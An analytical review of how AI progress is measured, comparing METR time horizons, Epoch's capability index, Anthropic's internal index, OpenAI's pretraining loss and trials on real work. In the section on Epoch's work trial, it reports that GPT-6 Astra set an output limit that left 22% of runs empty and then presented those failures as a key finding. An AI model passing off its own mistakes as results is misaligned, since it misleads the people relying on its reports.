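METR had also considered a spline, but explained in January (METR, 2026) that it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, wanted a method people could easily understand, and needed to run about 300,000 fits. Barry's test in March included a separate spline for each AI model, which did not beat the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage of tasks by using one spline for all 26 models.

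Their most surprising result is that the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their fuller version, rescaled with two constants, match METR's original horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale ($R^2$ = 0.996). This match is visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and their own recalculated horizons. So METR's plot may be a better record of ability than of time. It spaces the leading models sensibly, but the minutes on its axis are unreliable where $f$ is flat.

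METR's data can't show whether the flat stretch is a feature of software work or only of the tasks METR collected at those lengths, or what $f$ looks like above 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep one would make them stall while models kept improving.

A model's success rate could fall with task length because the risk of error builds up minute by minute. The same curve could also arise if each task were either feasible or not for the model, and fewer long tasks were feasible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task, though repeated runs can. In METR's data, repeated runs by the same model on the same task were either all successes or all failures 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent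 runs would have produced about 60%, so a model's eighth attempt at a task adds much less information than its first attempt at a new one.

### Errors in the human times

All the curves above treat each task's human time as exact, but for 29% of the 228 tasks that time is an expert's estimate, because there is no usable timing. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of 4.

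Random errors like these probably inflate the horizons of models near the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long. To correct for this, Barry added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the method is rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. A simpler check, capping task times at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

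In November 2026 ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's time horizons and their doubling time to include the uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 only if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical engineers by as much as individuals usually differ, and even then the doubling time would change by less than 10%.

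METR also ignores failed human attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after five, METR records two hours, though the failure suggests the task usually takes longer. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. For a model like Opus 4.6, this would roughly cancel Barry's correction for noise, so making only one of the two corrections could produce a less accurate estimate than METR's.

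ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and METR would be understating the growth in horizons. For example, if Opus 4.6's horizon should be twice as long and GPT-4's is correct, there would be 8.7 doublings between them instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be a little over a tenth shorter.

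### Changing the definition of a horizon

The doubling time changes much more when analysts redefine the horizon itself. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. On this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

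This alternative is too fragile to replace METR's definition. It defines the horizon as the task length at which two falling performance curves cross, one for people and one for the AI model. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. By this measure Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's inventor acknowledged that the figure would fall to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The inventor defended the measure by arguing that this change would move the forecast date for human-level reliability only from early to late 2026.

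Even the meaning of an 80% horizon is disputed. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026, fits a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can vary in difficulty. An 80% horizon could then mean either the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length.

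A model's success rate on a typical task of a given length can be far from its average over all tasks of that length. Suppose a model's odds of success on a typical hour-long task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A third of hour-long tasks are typical, a third have odds 20 times better, and a third have odds 20 times worse. The model's success rates are then 80%, 99% and 17%, which average 65%. If the model instead has even odds on a typical task, the easy and hard thirds balance and the average stays at 50%, so the 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by the typical task or by the average.

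Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to every run at a given length, on both easy and hard tasks, so its figure was already closer to the second definition. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but the numbers still differed. METR's 80% horizon for a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, while Moss's two versions gave about 110 minutes and 5 minutes.

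Barry had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading AI models. He suspected that Moss had mixed up errors in experts' time estimates with real variation in task difficulty. If an expert guesses 10 minutes for a task that really takes an hour, it will look like an unusually hard ten-minute task, and many such mistakes make difficulty seem to vary more than it does. This explains at least part of the gap well, and Moss agreed that it was plausible. Most of the alternative curves in Barry's later note also gave longer 80% horizons than METR's, so Moss's figure of 5 minutes is probably too low.

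### Growth curves that fit equally well

Moss also fitted four growth curves to METR's data to see whether growth was exponential or faster. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years.

| Growth of the time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Steadily accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
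| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length. Moss also tried a fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite at some date, but the fitted date stayed where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained no information about that date.

Kwa objected that Moss had used only the newer data, although METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected the older models to favour exponential growth or a power law slightly faster than exponential. Moss added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. None of the curves fits the whole period well, because growth speeds up around 2024. Moss's conclusion therefore holds against this objection, at least for data up to GPT-5.2. Nguyen and Fithian don't contradict it either, since they did not use release dates in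 their fits and say they are not challenging the exponential growth in METR's plot.

The estimated doubling time changes little under most reanalyses that keep the same definition of a horizon. Assuming exponential growth, Moss's statistical model gives 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's own estimate from Time Horizon 1.1. The AI models' relative standing also changes little, since METR's horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates. The strongest models' 50% horizons are reliable to within a factor of about two, provided that the human times have no large systematic error. Their 80% horizons are less reliable, and the data do not determine the shape of future growth.

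The new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, a larger change than ErnestScribbler's corrections made. They also made the estimates of individual models' horizons more precise. METR (2026) reported that the upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

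## Comparisons between indices of overall AI progress

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so reanalysing them can't show how fast AI is improving more generally. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more subjects. Researchers can compare its trend with the trends in time horizons, Anthropic's internal index, and how well OpenAI's models predict text.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

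The ECI covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but as Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out, a typical model has results on only a minority of them. Epoch AI can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models connect them. Take three invented models and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
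| Model A | 50% | |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | | 73% |

Under the item response formula, A's score of 50% means its ability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and B's score of 88% means its ability is two units higher. On the hard benchmark, B is one unit below the difficulty and C is one unit above it, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C were not tested on the same benchmark.

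This conclusion depends entirely on B. If some answers to the hard benchmark had leaked and raised B's score from 27% to 50%, C would seem only three units better than A, as would any other model that scored 73% on the hard benchmark and had not been tested on the easy one. The real index has many connecting models, so a single bad score does less harm, but Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results to give a model a score. It also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without new data about that model.

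Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI therefore adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad scores alike. In 2026 it also adopted a new statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that anything else people care about rises in proportion to the ECI.

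### From index points to hours

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase in time horizon, each year. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon can therefore describe the same progress. METR's results were not among the index's inputs at launch, so they did not produce this correspondence.

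The rule is only approximate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, apparently on the ECI scale. The 22-point gap should mean 4.4 doublings, or a horizon about 21 times as long. On METR's first suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 9 minutes and o3 had one of 94 minutes, only about ten times as long.

In February 2026 one forecaster used an ECI-type index to predict the time horizons of two models that METR had not yet measured, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster estimated models' abilities from ten difficult benchmarks, including four newer ones added to Epoch AI's data, and then fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight recent models. The line came very close to METR's figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

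People who answered the forecaster's online poll expected 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for Codex. The index gave a similar figure for Codex but a much higher one for Opus, mainly because of Opus's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test with no published result for Codex. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Adding this model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro harder, which moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus. The index now put Gemini clearly in the lead, at 11 hours. METR's own estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, higher than the revised prediction, but its confidence interval was so wide that it also included the poll's figure and the forecaster's guess. The forecast is therefore a poor test of whether the two measures agree, but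 it shows how much an index can depend on one connecting model when the newest models have few benchmarks in common.

### The speed-up of 2024

A claim that progress has sped up is easier to compare across measures, because the speed-up has a date and a size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI compared eight curves on each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this as it added later AI models.

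For three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The date is also approximate, since accounts of the change in the ECI range from early to late 2024.

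The mathematics index shares its main benchmarks with the ECI, so its agreement with the ECI is not separate confirmation. Time horizons come from different tasks, so their agreement with the ECI is more informative. But both measures cover the same companies' models, and both lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

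WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models much for these conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so an AECI score doesn't mean the same as an ECI score. To check whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the second by the slope of the first.

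METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying the pace of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely mostly on the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

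Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newer internal models, and that with public models alone, a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress would be a defensible reading. A jump alone does not fit the full data, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in slope fits well. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that, on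 the public ECI, outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend.

Anthropic's 1.9 is close to the rough doubling of speed in the ECI, but the two changes happened more than a year apart, so one does not confirm the other. If both applied to the leading models as a whole, progress would now be about four times as fast as before 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began that year, argues that this did not happen. In the public ECI, the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show none at that date. Anthropic's own progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and its models then caught up with OpenAI's.

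On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale training of models to reason. METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but is very uncertain and accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. The public data fit nostalgebraist's explanation at least as well. Under either explanation, the AECI is much stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic than of a second speed-up across the industry.

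### Predicting unseen text

Pretraining loss is a very different measure. Before developers train a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, they train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They can then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, the log-perplexity over $T$ tokens is

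$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_i.$$

Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

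The loss does not depend on human completion times, a pass mark, a scaffold or an item response model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that it also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. The loss would be an excellent independent check on the ECI and time horizons if it measured the same thing, because few of the errors that could affect both of them could also affect the loss.

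Loss does not seem to track recent gains in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although o3 scored 22 points higher for capability, and Lorica credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The time horizon of OpenAI's best models grew enormously in those years. Loss therefore can't confirm the speed-up of 2024, but it doesn't refute it either.

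The loss measurements may also contain errors. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The change may also be real but temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should slow when the backlog runs out. Results from one company on one sample of text are not yet enough to distinguish this from a lasting increase in the speed of progress.

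METR has another capability measure, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November 2026 report on AI models' research-related abilities. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR observed in December that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while the ECI and MCI had stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use many tokens of output. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model can write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering a benchmark question.

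The measures could be consistent if a model's score depends on both the quality of each prediction and how well the model uses a long answer. If models got better at using long answers from 2024 to 2025 and at individual predictions in 2026, the score could have kept rising at the same speed while the loss barely changed at first and then fell steeply.

| Measure | Start of speed-up | New speed ÷ old speed | Data in common with other measures |
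|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 2024 | 2 to 3 | Many public benchmarks |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | 2024 | 2 to 3 | Own tasks, but many of the same models |
| Mathematics index | 2024 | 2 to 3 | Main benchmarks also in the ECI |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | | Many of the same models |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 | Includes Epoch AI's public data |
| AECI, all developers' models | October 2025 | 1.4 | Includes Epoch AI's public data |
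| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 | No benchmarks, only some of the same models |

Only the ECI and time horizons offer a match in both date and size from largely separate tests.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis doubts even that match. He first objects that no index has meaningful intervals. In the ECI's formula with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those distances come from the logistic curve, but Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fitted their data equally well. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem and worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

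Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis argues that hours are a poor scale for capability. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we mean by ability. On METR's suite, that logarithm rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks passed, and the horizon doubles about every 6 percentage points.

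Uneven intervals do less damage to claims about a sudden change than to most other claims about speed. Let $c(t)$ be a model's true capability at time $t$ and let an index be some function of it, $y = g(c)$. The index then rises at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}.$$

If $g$ is smooth, $g'$ is nearly the same just before and just after a sudden change in speed, so it cancels when we divide one rate by the other. Even an index with badly uneven units would still give the right date for the change and roughly the right ratio of speeds. The cancellation is less exact when the two rates are averages over a year or more, as they are here, because $g'$ can change in that time.

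The same reasoning counts against a single capability behind all these measures. If the ECI and pretraining loss were both smooth functions of one quantity, their rates of change should have shifted at the same time and by the same ratio. Instead, one rate changed sevenfold while the other showed no break, which is too large a difference for units to explain.

This protection does not address Lewis's second objection, that the scale itself may be distorted. In 2024 developers released reasoning models, but researchers also released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability changes their scores more. Adding them may have skewed the ECI towards the skills that the newest models were best at.

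METR's suite has a similar division between its very short tasks and the longer ones from HCAST. Progress on the suite sped up at about the time models had mastered the short tasks and further gains depended on the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. The ECI and time horizons would then both show acceleration in 2024 because both had started to include reasoning tests, on which reasoning models do well.

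Long tasks probably separate models more sharply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, and at 95% accuracy per step it does so 60% of the time. But METR's curve uses log-odds rather than percentages, and on that scale success on the ten-step task rises only about 1.4 times as much as success on a single step. For tasks that models pass about half the time, this effect alone seems too small to explain a doubling of speed.

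Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Even if newer benchmarks are steeper, the ECI may correct for this properly, as its formula is meant to. Older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of them. Lewis expects no speed-up on WeirdML because it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, but Epoch AI has its own explanation for the same result, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

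The difference between companies makes it unlikely that the ECI's scale simply bends at a certain level of ability. If it did, every developer's progress should have appeared to speed up when its models reached that level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a score of 130, was already slightly above GPT-4o in 2024, yet nostalgebraist finds no speed-up in Anthropic's progress that year.

A tilt towards reasoning is harder to rule out, because it would have favoured OpenAI, which moved to reasoning models first. But it would only exaggerate the speed-up in overall capability, since OpenAI's models would still have improved quickly at reasoning.

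Refitting the ECI with only old benchmarks, or only new ones, would test this more directly. Lewis did not try it because the data are already sparse, and a smaller set could hide a real change. A fixed set of benchmarks would also distinguish poorly among either the early models or the recent ones, which is why Epoch AI combined benchmarks.

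## Benchmark results compared with performance on real work

The ECI, Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons all rest mainly on tasks that software can mark. In most jobs, a person decides whether the work is good enough, and models might do much worse by that standard than on benchmarks. If they all fell short by a similar amount, studies of real work would produce the same ranking as the benchmarks but lower estimates of how good each model is.

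### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This result can't confirm or contradict the ECI's ranking, because a test that every model fails doesn't show which models are better.

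*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the trial, held in October, which tested six leading models on five categories of work, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI marked each result against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it.

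A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still almost never finish the task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently. With a 65% chance on each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time, and with a 50% chance, about 0.1%. An employer would see two models that nearly always fail, though one is clearly better. To meet all ten half the time, a model would need about a 93% chance on each.

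The rubric scores fit the ECI's ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the top two models on the ECI, also led the work trial. If the trial had ranked its six models at random, that pair would have come top one time in 15. Their tie at 65% is unsurprising, since two ECI points correspond to a time horizon only about 1.3 times as long. This agreement is modest evidence, but the models are similar in ability, and even two good benchmarks often rank such models differently.

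Some of the failures are hard to blame on missing context. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but the graphic it designed contained too much information, whereas one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Since most benchmark tasks are clearly defined, this supports the view that benchmarks measure something narrower than the ability to do a job.

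The 65% also depends on which tasks Epoch AI kept. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the average low. Benchmark developers select tasks in a similar way. METR, for example, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If a model scores 65% on work tasks and 90% on a benchmark, some of the difference may come from when and how people chose the tasks.

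Scores are also low on GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and the leaders are familiar. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist partners, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and no more than 10.9% for any model from a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how much ordinary work AI can do. Safety filters also lowered the leaders' scores by blocking some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

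GDPx and the ECI may also agree on what the models are good at. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, though it ranked first overall. In Lee's figures, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led the ECI but scored 164 on software benchmarks to Fable 5.1's 167. A single general ability would not produce this pattern, so it is a small piece of the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske wanted, but one subject and two pairs of models are too few to rely on.

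### Work that people judge

The scoring method can change the result even when the task stays the same. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Code can pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that a reviewer would send it back. METR had earlier found that agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work than the well-specified tasks in its suite.

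A drop like this does not necessarily change the models' ranking. Suppose model A passes the automatic tests on 60% of tasks and model B on 40%. If reviewers accept half of each model's passing work, the success rates fall to 30% and 20%, and A is still ahead. But if they accept a third of A's passing work and three-quarters of B's, B leads by 30% to 20%. This could happen if A's developer had trained it heavily to pass tests without teaching it to write maintainable code. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need to know how often reviewers accept each model's passing work, as well as the average drop.

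In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newer models did better at designing evaluations. METR rated models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since none of the designs was useful. These ratings and benchmark scores both show that newer models are better, but almost any test would show that over a year. Two verbal grades also can't show whether the models' judgement is improving as fast as their coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

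Judgement may lag because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. It has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. Developers can therefore raise benchmark scores more easily than they can improve judgement. The benchmark gains would still be real, but in a narrower range of work than "research ability" suggests.

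*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one kind of research judgement more precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and agreed well, then tested whether models preferred the same proposal as the researchers in each pair.

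A human researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points, so it was only slightly better than guessing and probably worse than a human researcher.

Noise in the human judgements would make this gap look smaller, not larger. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the benchmark's answers and an individual researcher each identify it with probability $r$. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

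$$r^2 + (1-r)^2,$$

which is 77% when $r$ is about 87%. A model that identifies the better proposal with probability $m$ agrees with the benchmark's answers with probability

$$mr + (1-m)(1-r).$$

For this to equal 60%, $m$ must be about 64%. The real gap between researcher and model would then be 23 points, compared with the 17 that Baig and colleagues observed.

The calculation assumes there is a right answer. If researchers in this field share certain tastes, a low score shows only that the model doesn't share them. Discarding the uncertain pairs also made the researchers' agreement higher than it would be on an ordinary set of proposals.

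### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, grouped by how long OpenAI thinks each task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
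|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. On METR's tasks, doubling the length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. At OpenAI, going from the shorter band to the longer one lowered them by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, which is close to 0.6 on average. Between March and October, the log-odds rose by 1.05 in the shorter band and 1.28 in the longer one. At 0.6 per doubling, we would expect these gains if the horizon had doubled every 3.3 to 4 months. METR's latest task suite, TH2, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

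The October figures imply a 50% horizon of two to three hours, while GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly 15 times as long. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that METR's tasks are unrealistically easy for AI, because METR mostly times people who are new to a project. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

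OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. If the estimated human times refer to people like them, a task listed at 2.5 hours might take one of METR's contractors 12 to 45 hours. Who does the work could explain the whole gap, even if METR's tasks were otherwise like OpenAI's. So the gap is weak evidence that benchmarks measure something too narrow.

Differences between types of work at OpenAI are better evidence. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. With a slope of 0.6, a 16-fold change in task length would produce the same difference. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, but they would have to be much shorter to explain the whole difference. Reporting a single horizon for "research" leaves out most of this variation.

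The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal 80% horizon seems to conflict with a doubling every three or four months, but the choice of success rate may explain it. A separate logistic curve through each month's two figures gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 133 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely grows, because success rates improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% figures are rough, since they extend that curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Still, the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's own figures. Growth rates on real work and on benchmarks may therefore agree at one level of reliability but not at another.

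OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the figures understate progress. Some of the improvement may have come from the researchers learning to write better instructions.

### People working with AI

Most AI models used at work are directed by a person, whose habits affect the result. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts that using AI tools made the developers about 20% slower. The best models already had time horizons of an hour or more by then, so people often cite the trial as proof that benchmark results don't carry over to real work.

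*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the trial's result on the assumption that the effects of AI tools vary between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic experiments. On that assumption, repeated trials of the same AI models could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in completion time to a 193% increase. The chance that AI slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%, so this one trial is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

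METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but it no longer trusts the data. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI halved the working time of half of all developers and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be a quarter. But if everyone who benefited stayed away, the trial would show no saving. Becker and colleagues say a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some people too. They also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

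Surveys avoid these problems but have others. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It also distinguishes between AI's effect on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but their work is worth no more if nobody needed the other nine.

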